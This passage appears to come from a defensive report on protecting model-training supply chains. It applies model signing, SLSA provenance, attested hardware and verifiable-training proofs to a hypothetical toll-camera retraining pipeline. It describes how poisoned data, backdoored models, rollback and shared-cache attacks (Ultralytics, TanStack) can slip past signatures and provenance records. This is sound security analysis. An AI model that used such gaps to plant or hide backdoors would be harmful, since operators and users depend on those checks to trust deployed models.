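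Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that trainers publish a cryptographic commitment to their data, which works like a sealed list. A trainer could later prove that a particular record is or is not on the list without revealing the others. However, this proves only what is on the list, and a dishonest trainer could have trained on other data.

### The cost of hashing

Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to sign a large model. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a one-terabyte file in 800 seconds, or 19 per cent of the time it took to save the file. Hashing and signing Llama-3.1-405B, whose files total 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes. The signing itself, including contact with the log, took about half a second.

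*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing to the GPU that trains or runs the model. Hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Sentry's fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. The 269-fold speedup was with SHA-3. With SHA-256, which modern CPUs speed up with special instructions, the same GPU was at most 30 times as fast.

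These speedups depend heavily on a slow baseline. The ordinary processor took 26 seconds to hash 8.6 gigabytes, or about 0.3 gigabytes a second. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 48 gigabytes of gemma-7b in 1.7 seconds, or about 28 gigabytes a second, by working on many pieces at once. The machines differ, so the comparison is rough, but a large server can evidently achieve much of the gain without a GPU. Sentry also checks the weights after they reach the GPU's memory, so it can catch changes made on the operator's own disk, which may matter more than its speed.

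Sentry can also check a dataset while the model trains on it. For each data supplier, it keeps a running total of hashes that does not depend on the order of the items. The training program can therefore shuffle data from many suppliers and still check each supplier's signature at the end. In a test with 50,000 small images in batches of 32, these checks took 13 per cent of data-processing time, compared with 41 per cent on an ordinary processor. For 40,000 texts, they took 5 per cent, compared with 76 per cent on an ordinary processor.

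The totals are complete only after a full pass through the data. By then the model has already learned from any altered image, so the operator has to discard the run if the check fails. Gan and Ghodsi also describe the hash as covering only an image's pixels, so the authority would have to include the label to detect relabelling like Dahme's.

### Signing inside the camera

Signing images when they reach the server does not stop an impostor from sending forged ones, so protection against route 2 has to begin in the camera. Suppose each of the 2,000 cameras has its own private key in a chip that will not release it. For every image, the camera signs a short record that contains the image's hash, the provisional label, the camera's number, a counter and the time. The server keeps a list of the cameras' public keys and rejects any image without a valid record.

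As with any signature, a valid record identifies camera 812 only if nobody else has the camera's key. Even then, malicious software on the camera can make the chip sign any picture, and a genuine camera will sign a picture of a staged scene. An attacker who owns a camera can get valid signatures by using it, so C2PA overstates the protection when it says that a signature traceable to the sensing device gives assurance against inputs designed to extract a model.

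The counter prevents replay, which a signature alone cannot do because a recorded transmission still carries its valid signature. If the last image the server accepted from camera 812 was number 5,050, the server refuses any image numbered 5,050 or lower, so replayed images from the foggy night are not counted again. The camera has to keep its counter through power cuts, or the server will reject its genuine images after a restart. The numbers can also reveal a copied key, because a thief's forged image 5,051 will have the same number as the real camera's own image 5,051.

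Counters do not show when the camera signed an image, so an attacker who intercepts a batch could hold it for weeks and deliver it before anything newer arrives. Timestamps let the server refuse old images, but Stokes and colleagues warn that an attacker may control the local clock. They suggest a trusted timestamp service or a shared ledger that preserves the order of entries. The authority could also send every camera a new random number each day and require it in the signed record. A record signed before the camera received that day's number cannot contain it, so the server can reject old recordings.

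### Stolen keys and old versions

Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, and some account holders can change hundreds of models. Signing with short-lived certificates leaves no long-lived signing key to steal, but a thief can still steal the login. If the site signs models automatically on upload, as in Kaggle's prototype, it would presumably sign the thief's model in the victim's name.

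The authority can reduce this risk by limiting signing to one closely guarded workflow and monitoring the transparency log for unexpected signatures. After a theft, it must configure its cameras to stop trusting the key. Because a thief can backdate a bare signature, the authority also needs reliable signing times to separate genuine older models from the thief's. The log can supply these times.

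An attacker can reuse an old signed model without stealing a key. Suppose the authority discovers in May that March's model contains a backdoor. The model's signature is still valid, so an attacker who controls the download server can send it to the cameras again. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) calls this a rollback attack and recommends that recipients check the signed name and version as well as the signer. Each camera could refuse any version number lower than its current one. The authority would then have to sign February's model again under a higher number to return to it.

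An attacker could block May's model and leave the camera running April's, and version numbers would not help because the camera would have received no sign of a newer version. The authority could issue a signed notice each month that identifies the current version and expires after a few weeks, so that a camera without a fresh notice raises an alarm. Kliukovkin treats freshness as an open question.

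### Files outside the signature

An attacker may leave every signed file intact and add an unsigned one that the application also loads. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, recommends strict verification. In this mode, verification fails if the folder contains an unsigned file. The verification program also has an option to ignore unsigned files, which operators should avoid in production.

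Publishers leave a similar gap when they sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through the templates and settings around a model, which publishers often change after signing. Signing the entire release and checking it whenever the model runs prevents the attack, but the study finds that publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

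Conversion also breaks the link to the original signature. To fit the model into the memory of the authority's cameras, engineers might quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This produces a new file with a new hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the conversion to meet the study's standard for letting an outsider recreate the file exactly. A signature from whoever converted the model shows who published the new file, but not whether it faithfully represents the original.

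In a trial with four collections, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit after supplying two kinds of missing settings. The authority should therefore convert its own models, record every setting and sign the result.

### Checks that nobody runs

In the face datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, published hashes gave little protection because most download scripts ignored them. Signatures can fail in the same way if they aren't checked. Kliukovkin found in 2026 that some publishers were signing models, but that verification on the machines running them was still manual. KServe, a widely used system for running models, normally downloads a model after the platform has finished its security checks, and accepts whatever bytes the storage returns.

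Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check at download, which KServe's developers were still reviewing. Red Hat offers a preview of a component that verifies models before a program starts. Such a check must refuse to start the model if the bundle is missing, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the bundle. A setting that only logs a warning can help during a changeover, but it does not stop attacks.

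Speed is a poor reason to skip the check. For a 140-gigabyte model, Kliukovkin found that hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to the download time, while reading it all again afterwards to hash it added 53 per cent.

### What signing closes

The authority can consider route 2 (forged or replayed input) closed if every camera has its own key, outsiders cannot extract or use that key, and the server rejects unsigned and repeated records. Someone who controls a genuine camera can still send harmful images, which is route 1.

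For edits to stored data (route 5), signing removes the earlier need to assume that an intruder cannot rewrite the hashes. The authority has to assume only that the intruder cannot use the signing key, so the key should not be on the storage server. The cameras' own signatures protect the original images even from the server's administrator, provided that the administrator cannot change the list of public keys. Final labels and cropped images are created later, so they depend on the authority's signature. The authority should have different people edit them and sign the manifest, because an employee who can do both can still poison the set.

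The authority can also sign the released model to block the part of route 8 in which someone swaps it. Every camera must check the whole folder against the expected signer and version just before loading it, and refuse to load it if anything is missing. The training workflow must check March's model the same way before starting April's training from its weights. This check doesn't detect poisoning that was already in the model when the authority signed it.

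## Applying the SLSA supply-chain framework to model training

The road authority's signature on April's model shows that the files have not changed since signing, but not which scripts trained the model, which images they read or which earlier model they started from. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") addresses the same gap for ordinary programs. It specifies what the record of how a program was built must contain, and its levels grade how hard that record is to forge.

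*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) traces SLSA to internal controls at Google that stop any single employee from changing production code without approval. Google published a general version in 2021 and later donated it to OpenSSF. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a second track, for source code, to the existing one for builds (SLSA, 2025).

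### Build levels and source levels

A build is any process that turns input files into output files, such as compiling a program. It runs on a build platform, which includes the machines, the software and the people who operate them. One part of the platform, the control plane, starts each job and writes the provenance record. The customer's commands run in a separate environment.

At Build Level 1, the platform writes a record automatically, but the record may be incomplete and unsigned. It helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the code, but anyone can forge it. At Level 2, the build runs on a hosted platform instead of somebody's workstation, and the platform signs the record so that recipients can detect changes made after the build. At Level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the customer's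 build commands. According to SLSA, an attacker then needs to exploit a vulnerability beyond most adversaries' capabilities to forge the record.

The Source track has four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system such as Git. At Level 2, the service that hosts the code preserves its full history and issues signed evidence of who made each change and when. At Level 3, the service continuously enforces the organisation's rules, for example that every change must pass certain tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, the line of development from which the organisation makes releases. A level covers only changes made after the organisation switched on the relevant controls.

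To check these records, a verifier keeps a list of trusted platforms and the highest level at which it trusts each one. It checks that one of those platforms signed the record and that the hash in the record matches the file. Then it compares the code repository and the build's settings with expected values, and rejects the file if it finds a setting it does not recognise. SLSA makes it optional to repeat these checks for the build's inputs.

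### Threats A to I

SLSA labels attacks from A to I according to where they enter the supply chain. Its example of threat E is the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders compromised the build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. The table applies the nine threats to the toll cameras.

| Threat | Example for the cameras | SLSA's answer |
|---|---|---|
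| A. Producer | The authority itself plants a backdoor. | None |
| B. Modifying the source | One engineer adds a line that relabels some lorries. | Two-person review at Source Level 4 |
| C. Source code management | An administrator of the code-hosting service edits the scripts. | The verifier should trust only services that restrain their administrators. |
| D. External build parameters | An engineer trains the model from an unreviewed branch. | The verifier compares the record with expected values. |
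| E. Build process | Another customer's job interferes with the training run. | Isolation at Build Level 3 |
| F. Artifact publication | Someone uploads a model trained elsewhere. | The model has no matching record from the expected platform. |
| G. Distribution channel | The download server sends the cameras an altered model. | Each camera checks the model and its record. |
| H. Package selection | The authority downloads a model whose name resembles a well-known one. | None for look-alike names |
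| I. Usage | A camera still has its factory password. | None |

According to the specification, SLSA ["does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software"] (threat A), though it can reduce the risk from insiders within an organisation that the recipient trusts. A cautious reading for retraining is that a vendor's Level 3 record shows how the vendor made a model, but a dishonest vendor can make a backdoored model by a fully documented process.

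SLSA also excludes dependencies from an artifact's level, which matters every month because each model starts from the previous one: "the SLSA level of an artifact is independent of the level of its dependencies". The designers wanted organisations to start with their riskiest software, and a level that covered all dependencies would have forced them to start at the far end of the supply chain. As a result, April's model could reach Build Level 3 even if nobody has any record of how March's model was made. The authority has to check March's record separately, then February's, and so on back to the first model.

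### A record for April's model

Chaudhuri and colleagues treat a training run as a build that takes training code, software libraries and datasets as inputs and produces a model. They treat preprocessing as a separate build that produces a dataset. They recommend giving each transformed dataset its own provenance record with a link to the original data. A set of cropped images, for example, would have one record, and the model trained on it would have another.

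In the toll system, the authority's training scripts are the source. April's training set, March's model and the software libraries are dependencies, and the new checkpoint is the output. A simplified record, with invented values and shortened hashes, might look like this:

| Field | Value for April | What the authority can detect |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Toll model for April, hash 7c1e… | A swapped model (route 8) |
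| `builder.id` | The data centre's isolated training service | A run on an unapproved platform (routes 7 and 8) |
| `buildType` | Camera retraining, version 2 | A record that describes a different kind of job |
| `externalParameters`: code | Repository "toll-training", branch "main" | Unreviewed scripts (route 6) |
| `externalParameters`: data | Training-set manifest, hash 2b90… | A training set other than the signed one (route 5) |
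| `externalParameters`: starting model | Toll model for March, hash e51d… | A swapped starting model (route 8) |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Exact version of the scripts; software image with all libraries, hash a083… | An altered library (route 6) |
| `internalParameters` | Processor type and driver versions | Nothing by itself, but useful for debugging |
| `metadata` | Run 412, started 30 April 22:00, finished 1 May 05:30 | Nothing by itself, but useful in an investigation |

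Each entry is useful only if the authority has an independent value to compare it with. For the training set, that value is the hash of the manifest the authority signed before training. The list of expected values for the data and starting model changes every month, so an attacker might try to change that list instead of the model. SLSA suggests that two people approve changes to the list.

No field in the record covers poisoned input from a genuine camera (route 1), forged input (route 2) or dishonest labels (route 4). If the signed training set contains a stickered car, the record still identifies that set correctly.

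I put the hashes of the data and the starting model under `externalParameters` because SLSA requires that list to be complete at Build Level 3, the top level. Input files would normally go under `resolvedDependencies`, but that list needs only a "best effort" at completeness, even at Level 3, so a model could reach that level with a record that omits its training data. If the training service takes the manifest's hash as a setting, the hash must appear in the record.

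Even then, the record shows which hash the service received, but the scripts could still read other files. Level 3 does not forbid network access, so a script could download 500 extra images during training without the record showing it. The first draft of SLSA had a stricter top level that required fixed dependencies, no undeclared inputs and a complete list of everything used. Version 1.0 dropped these requirements, though a future Build Level 4 may restore them. They matter more for retraining than for most software because the inputs determine the model's behaviour. The authority can apply them itself by blocking the job's network access and having a reviewed script check every file against the manifest.

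Even at Level 3, the customer's commands may supply the output's hash for the `subject` field, and the control plane need not check that the job produced that file. SLSA accepts this because any build could copy a finished file from its input to its output. A valid record is therefore evidence of training only if the script has been reviewed and does train the model.

### Google's adaptation

Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA records and Sigstore signatures to models, hoping that the transparency that protects ordinary software would also help secure machine learning. Sigstore's *Model Transparency*, the code repository behind the OMS signing program, includes a prototype that trains small TensorFlow and PyTorch models on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small labelled images, and generates provenance through GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. The prototype shows that an existing build service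 can produce a provenance record for a model. Because it uses a fixed benchmark, it does not test the harder part of retraining, in which the data change every month and come from outside parties.

Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google was adopting SLSA's format to sign model provenance. The provenance record ties each model to the service account (an account used by a program instead of a person) that trained it, so that an insider cannot overwrite the weights unnoticed. Higher build levels were proving difficult because training takes a long time, uses specialised processors and is hard to isolate. In addition, whoever starts the job must not be able to control the part of the platform that writes the record.

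Training jobs can also receive input in more ways than ordinary builds. Because restarting is expensive, many training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a run already under way. Build Level 3 prohibits a platform from offering such a channel unless the provenance record captures everything that passes through it. The authority's overnight runs don't need one because they are short enough to restart.

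The Google paper describes several ways to find out what a training job actually read. The loading and saving libraries can log each dataset and model, but it is difficult to cover every way a program might open a file. Storage systems can record every file access, but engineers struggle to match those low-level logs to models. The ideal is a sandbox that blocks everything outside a declared list of inputs and outputs, but the organisation must run all its training jobs that way. In 2024 Google was exploring using its existing access logs to fill in the provenance records, partly because full isolation seemed costly.

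The paper overstates how well Google's internal controls and SLSA work when it says that they address nearly every risk it discusses and that data cataloguing deals with the rest. Those risks include data poisoned before Google imported it and labellers who mislabel on purpose. A catalogue can help Google find the affected models once someone discovers the poison, but does not keep poison out. The paper also acknowledges that Google's data provenance does not yet convey the integrity of the data.

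### Images are harder to review than code

One of SLSA's guiding principles is "Trust code, not individuals". People make mistakes, lose passwords and sometimes act maliciously, whereas code is "static and analyzable", so SLSA traces software back to code that others can inspect. This works because a competent programmer can often tell what a line of code does by reading it. A training image's effect on the model depends on the other images and on the training process, so a reviewer cannot tell what it does from the image alone.

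Chaudhuri and colleagues say that human review of training data may be expensive or infeasible because datasets are large and change often. Volume is only part of the difficulty in the toll system, where labelling staff already look at all 100,000 images once a month. A labeller who sees a car with a yellow sticker will correctly label it "car". To detect the attack, someone would have to notice that hundreds of cars in the set have the same sticker and have some reason to find that suspicious.

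Two-person review has the same problem. If the authority keeps DVC's pointer file in Git alongside its scripts, adding April's images changes a single hash in that file. Source Level 4 requires two people to approve the change, but they see only one string of characters replaced by another. SLSA lists unreviewable changes as a threat. In its example, an attacker hides a malicious message in a JPEG file while the reviewer sees only raw binary data, and the remedy is to display the picture and its embedded metadata. Displaying a poisoned image of a stickered car would let the reviewer see the sticker, but would not reveal that the image is poisoned.

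The authority would probably let a program commit each month's data. SLSA allows an organisation to permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review, although SLSA's own threat analysis recommends that two people review even changes written by robots. A robot counts as trusted only if no one person can influence its identity or code. That condition does not cover the data it commits, which here come from 2,000 roadside cameras.

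The nearest equivalent to two-person review is to have two people from different firms label every image independently. This would roughly double the cost of labelling, and it would expose a dishonest labeller whenever the other answers correctly. It would not check whether the image itself is safe to train on.

Field data also fit awkwardly into SLSA, which traces provenance back only as far as source, meaning something that people directly wrote or reviewed. SLSA treats every other input as a dependency, which is always the output of an earlier build. A camera image has no author, so the authority might treat the camera as a small build platform and its signed capture record as the provenance. That provenance would go back no further than the scene on the street, which anyone can change by parking a car there.

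### Recording a dataset by name or by item

A provenance record can identify a dataset by its name, by the hash of every item in it, or by something in between. Chaudhuri and colleagues left this choice open. A name takes up almost no space, but the contents under it can change, as with the folder named "april". Hashing every item lets the operator check whether a particular image was in the training set, but requires more storage and effort.

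For the toll cameras, the SHA-256 hashes of 100,000 images take up only 3.2 megabytes. The hashes of 400 million images would take up 12.8 gigabytes, which is still little compared with the images themselves but too much to put in every provenance record. The record can instead hold just the hash of the manifest or the root of a Merkle tree, provided that the operator keeps the full list elsewhere.

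Both methods assume a fixed dataset. In a footnote, the Google paper says that data written continuously from real-world use, such as anonymised search logs, might need a more specialised approach. The authority avoids the problem by freezing a snapshot once a month. An operator that updates a model with every new rating has no obvious point at which to hash the dataset, and would have to sign small batches instead.

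### Training runs that nobody can repeat

For ordinary software, two independent platforms can build a program from the same inputs and compare the results. If the files are identical bit for bit, the recipient does not have to trust either platform alone. This is one way to meet SLSA's build requirements, but it is not mandatory, partly because some builds are hard to make repeatable.

Training often cannot be reproduced exactly, because random choices and small differences in the order of calculations can lead to different weights even when the code and data are the same. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that operators cannot reconstruct a model's provenance afterwards. A software company that loses its build log can, in principle, rerun the build to get a new one. If the authority loses the record for March's model, a second run may produce a somewhat different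 model, and comparing the two will not show whether the original run was clean. The authority therefore has to write the record during training and keep it for as long as any later model descends from March's.

Reusing old results can carry an outdated input into a new model, as Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found with undeclared code files. SLSA Build Level 3 addresses a similar problem by requiring a build's output to be the same whether or not the platform reuses stored intermediate results. To comply, the authority would have to identify its stored crops by every input used to produce them, including the cropping script and its settings.

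### A release gate without results

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose to fill in what SLSA leaves vague about training. LLM stands for large language model, but most of the scheme would suit the toll cameras as well. The trainer signs six kinds of claim about how a model came about:

- the datasets, with versions or hashes, and the rules for sampling from them
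- the training scripts, settings and code version
- the libraries and the software environment
- the training settings, such as batch size and random seeds
- the type of processor and its drivers
- the start and end times, a checksum of the training log and the hashes of the outputs

Six more claims about the release cover the model's identity, its file format, any embedded code, malware scan results, a summary of basic tests and the permissions the model needs to run. The signed training claims use the format of in-toto, a framework that SLSA also recommends for statements about steps in a supply chain. Each signature covers the hash of the model, so nobody can attach one model's claims to another.

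A program called a promotion gate checks the claims before the model enters a training or production system, then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model from a public hub in a format that can run code when someone opens it. The model has no signing identity, so the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the organisation opens the model in an isolated environment and sees unexpected network traffic, the gate can block it. For the authority, such a gate would examine March's model before anyone reuses its weights in the April run.

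The proposal has no empirical results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to test it on a malicious software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They intend to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantines everything would score perfectly on that measure, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless models will matter just as much.

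According to their threat model, scans of a model's files cannot fully detect subtle backdoors. CoSAI also recommends that producers make signed claims about their models, because consumers can rarely inspect the training data or pipeline. A signature makes the producer answerable for a claim, but it does not detect backdoors, and the consumer still has to decide whether to believe the claim.

The gate should also check that test results belong to the model under review. Otherwise, someone could submit April's model with March's accuracy figures. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla propose signed records that tie each measurement to the hashes of its inputs, the policy in force and the setting in which the model will run.

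### No track for data or models

Chaudhuri and colleagues asked in 2024 whether SLSA needed extra fields for data. SLSA version 1.2 has none, although its general fields can hold the hash of any file, and anyone may add extension fields. SLSA's *Current activities* page lists two tracks in development, neither for data or models. One of them, the Build Environment track, would help detect tampering with the computers that run a build.

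The Dependency track is closer to what retraining needs. It would produce a signed record for every outside component an organisation brings in. In the current draft, Level 1 requires an inventory of these components, Level 2 requires them all to arrive through a controlled channel that verifies their identity, and Level 3 prevents anyone from bypassing that channel. An operator could apply the same idea to public image collections and downloaded models. But by design, the draft leaves the choice of scans to the operator, so even a component at Level 3 might never have been checked for malicious content.

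OpenSSF has concentrated on signatures, and the only release for models that its *AI/ML Security Working Group* (2026) highlights is version 1.0 of its model-signing specification. Gan and Ghodsi observed in 2025 that SLSA, in-toto and similar frameworks do not specifically address machine learning or the size of its files. An operator who claims "SLSA Build Level 3" for a model is therefore applying a software standard by analogy, and the assurance case should state what the record covers.

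### Routes 6, 7 and 8 on an honest platform

We assume for now that the people who run the training platform are honest and that no intruder controls it. The next section discusses whether an operator has grounds to believe this.

Under that assumption, the authority can block the part of route 6 in which one employee, or a thief with one employee's password, alters the authority's scripts. This requires Source Level 4 for all preprocessing and training code, a check that the run used the reviewed version with approved settings, and an honest, attentive second reviewer. SLSA does not protect against two people who collude, a reviewer who approves changes without reading them, or malicious code that looks harmless.

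Outside libraries remain a weak point in route 6. The authority can detect a changed copy of a library by pinning its hash, and can detect a version that does not come from the official source by checking the library's SLSA record. Neither check helps if the official code contains malicious code, whether the library's developers or someone else put it there. The authority can still limit its exposure by using fewer libraries and delaying updates until others have had time to find problems.

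For route 7, Build Level 3 prevents interference from other customers' jobs and from earlier jobs on the same machines. By definition, it does not cover dishonest administrators, so protection against this route depends mostly on the assumption that the platform is honest.

For route 8, the authority can now reject a model trained elsewhere even if it is signed with the authority's release key, because the attacker would also need a matching record from the training platform. The cameras, or a release service they trust, must check both the signature and the record. Long runs also need protection during training. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that an attacker could corrupt a saved checkpoint and wait for an interrupted job to resume from it, which signing every checkpoint prevents.

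The record also names the model from which April's training started, but not the one that supplied the provisional labels. If the authority added the hash of the onboard model to each camera's signed image record, it would know which earlier models influenced April's, though not whether any of them carried a backdoor. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) cautions that a signed SLSA record may establish how an artifact was built, but is not automatically proof that the system is safe.

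## Whether the record of a training run can be believed

The provenance record for April's model is good evidence only if nobody tampered with the training platform during the run. In two attacks on widely used software libraries, the records were genuine and accurate, but the software was malicious.

### Malicious packages with valid attestations

Ultralytics is a Python library for image recognition that a road authority might well use to train its cameras' model. In December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions through PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* describes two rounds. In the first, the attackers tampered with a cache of files that automated jobs reuse. The project's own release workflow on GitHub used that cache, so it built malicious packages and published them with valid attestations. In the second, they published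 with an old access token that the project had never revoked, and those versions had no attestations.

On 11 May 2026, an attacker took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, which developers use to build websites in JavaScript. TanStack's account, republished as traeai's *Postmortem*, traces the malicious releases to an automated check that ran code from an outsider's proposed change. That code could write to a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow loaded the cache about eight hours later, the attacker's code ran inside the workflow and used its short-lived login to publish to npm, the JavaScript registry. The packages stole passwords and keys from computers that installed them and tried to spread through other packages that the victims maintained. SLSA (2026) puts the spread at more than 170 packages, some under the name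 of the AI company Mistral.

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid SLSA provenance, which correctly identified the build platform, the code repository and the workflow. A recipient who compared them with the expected values would have found no mismatch.

The first round of malicious Ultralytics releases had valid provenance and came 17 months before the TanStack attack, which people often call the first such case. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* claims only that it was the first documented case on npm.

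Several news reports also said that the TanStack packages had reached SLSA Build Level 3. The SLSA project has corrected them, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so no build may plant files in a cache that another build uses. The project argues that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack. It has an interest in defending its own framework, but the argument holds for the shared cache, without which the attacker's code would not have reached the release workflow. SLSA does not cover the unsafe automated check that first let that code run.

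On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by handing its build to a shared workflow that its own developers do not write. The project must then trust whoever controls that workflow, because they can compromise the builds of every project that uses it.

The short-lived login did not protect TanStack either, because the attacker was already inside the job while the login was valid. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) called the arrangement a double-edged sword, because one compromised workflow can obtain publishing rights for every package tied to its repository.

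### How attestations helped the investigators

The Ultralytics attestations shortened the search for the cause of the attack, though they did not stop it. Together with the entries in Sigstore's transparency log, they showed that the first malicious versions had come through the project's release workflow and not through a stolen token. The malicious code therefore had to have come from the source repository or entered during the build, and investigators later found the tampered cache. In the second round, the missing attestations and the lack of repository activity suggested that the attacker had used a stolen token.

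Installers could also have protected users by detecting a missing attestation, but only if they had a record that the package should have one. PyPI hopes that tools will start to record the expected provenance of each package and flag its absence.

In the TanStack case, the useful clue was a mismatch outside the provenance. The malware broke the project's tests, so both release runs failed and skipped the normal publishing step, yet new packages appeared on npm. According to SLSA, an alarm for packages published by a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no alarm of its own and learned of the attack from outside researchers roughly half an hour after the first release. In its postmortem, TanStack counts the broken tests as luck, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

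### The same failure on a training platform

Neither attack targeted a training platform, so applying them to retraining pipelines is an inference. These pipelines also keep caches, for example of cropped images, downloaded libraries and checkpoints. Suppose the road authority tests a contractor's new cropping script on the platform that also runs the monthly training, and both jobs share a cache of finished crops. The contractor's script could leave altered crops there for the April run to load. April's record would correctly list the reviewed training scripts, the signed manifest and March's model, but the April model could still contain a backdoor.

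The authority would probably take much longer to notice an attack than TanStack did. Researchers could read the malicious JavaScript and see what it did, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights, and a well-made backdoor doesn't cause any tests to fail. Independent rebuilding, which SLSA also suggests, is less useful for models because untampered training runs can produce different results.

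Some easier precautions also work well for training runs. The authority can give test jobs and release jobs separate caches, prevent training scripts from accessing the signing login, and raise an alarm whenever a model appears from a run that failed or has not finished.

A signed record would also help investigators after a poisoning is discovered. If the authority finds that April's model is poisoned and has no valid record, somebody probably brought the model in from elsewhere. If the record is valid, investigators can concentrate on the training run and its inputs. They still should not assume that the reviewed training script produced the weights, because TanStack's attacker published files from inside a genuine job without using the job's publishing step.

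### Attested hardware

The authority rents its training machines, so it has to trust the people who run them. Some processors can reduce the need for that trust by isolating a region of memory, called a trusted execution environment, from the rest of the machine and its administrators. The processor hashes the software that starts inside this region and signs the hash. A customer can check the signature remotely before sending any data.

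Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, apply this to the whole life of a model. All three work at Intel, which makes the processors in their prototype. A client program on the training platform does the following:

1. It hashes every dataset and model that enters the job and has a verification service compare the hashes with known good values.
2. It checks the signed measurements of the hardware and software before the job starts.
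3. It monitors the job as it runs, including changes to the weights and settings and any new inputs.
4. It signs a record of the job with a key generated inside the protected region. The record contains the hashes of the records for all inputs, so a verifier can follow the lineage back from one model to the next.
5. It enters the record in a transparency log.

The monitoring in step 3 goes beyond an ordinary SLSA record. The team tested the prototype by fine-tuning (further training an existing model) BERT (a small language model) and a text-ranking system based on two models of about 2 billion weights each. Monitoring made training less than 8 per cent longer in every test. At that rate, the authority's run of seven and a half hours would take less than 36 minutes longer.

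The 8 per cent figure is preliminary, and Spoczynski and colleagues give no timings to support it. They also warn that continuously attesting every component adds significant overhead, and they suggest full checks at critical stages with lighter ones in between. An operator who wants continuous checking should therefore expect higher overhead. They base their security analysis on the design and do not report attacking the prototype.

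Atlas depends on a processor that works as designed and has no known vulnerabilities, and on honest operators of the log and the verification service. Its threat model leaves out physical attacks on the machines and side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from effects such as timing or power use. Leaving out physical attacks is a serious limit for route 7, since the staff of a rented data centre can open the machines.

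Large models also need more hardware than Atlas covers. Atlas protects data moving between the processor and the GPU, but it describes attestation of the GPU itself as a remaining gap and leaves training across several machines to future work. One attested processor might be enough to train the toll model, but it is not enough for a large language model.

Whether Atlas would stop a poisoned cache depends on how the authority sets Atlas up. If the client treats cached crops as inputs and has correct hashes for them, it will detect altered ones. The authority would have to compute those hashes itself each month, because new crops have no known good hashes until somebody it trusts has made the crops. If nobody lists the cache as an input, the hardware can produce a valid attestation for a poisoned run.

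### Checking a run by repeating parts of it

A verifier can also check the computation instead of the machine. In proof-of-learning, a scheme introduced in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints and logs so that the verifier can repeat parts of the run and compare the results. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, object that a dishonest trainer can often manipulate these logs or choose which checkpoints to show.

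Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, asked how a trainer could prove which data a model had learned from. Their method relies on models temporarily overfitting to examples they have just seen. If the trainer claims that a batch came right before a checkpoint, the checkpoint should perform unusually well on that batch. The trainer also commits to the random seed in advance, which makes it harder to invent a training history later. The method suits most common ways of training large models and needs no attested hardware, but the verifier needs access to checkpoints and data, and the evidence is statistical. A handful of poisoned images among 100,000 could easily be too few to detect clearly.

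The authority already owns its data and scripts, so it could save a checkpoint every few minutes and repeat some stretches of the run on its own machine. But a dishonest platform needs to cheat only once, for example by replacing the weights with those of a backdoored model between two steps, and spot checks may miss it. If the authority repeats 10 of 100 stretches, chosen at random after the run, it has a 10 per cent chance of picking the one where the weights were replaced. It also has to tolerate small numerical differences between machines, and an attacker could try to hide a small change among them.

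Akgül and colleagues report far better odds of detection from partial checks. In a simulation of 200 participants training a model together, checking 10 per cent of the steps had a more than 99 per cent chance of catching tampering within two rounds. Random checks at that rate reach 99 per cent only if the attacker alters about 44 steps (the chance of missing all 44 is 0.9^44, just under 0.01). The result is therefore reassuring about persistent tampering, such as a changed learning rate, but is little evidence that partial checks would catch a single substitution.

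### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Akgül and colleagues apply such proofs to every step of a fine-tuning run, so the check does not depend on which steps a verifier picks.

Before training, the trainer publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the dataset. Each leaf covers an example, its label and details such as its source and licence. The trainer also publishes a hash of the starting model and a hash of the training plan, which fixes the learning rate and other settings. For every training step, the trainer then proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the change to the weights followed from it. In the simplest form of training, the rule is

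new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient,

where the gradient indicates how the error on the batch would change with each weight. The proof covers both the gradient and the update, within a stated tolerance for rounding. Each step's proof is tied to the hashes of the model before and after it, so the trainer cannot leave out a step or slip in another. Software finally combines all these proofs into one.

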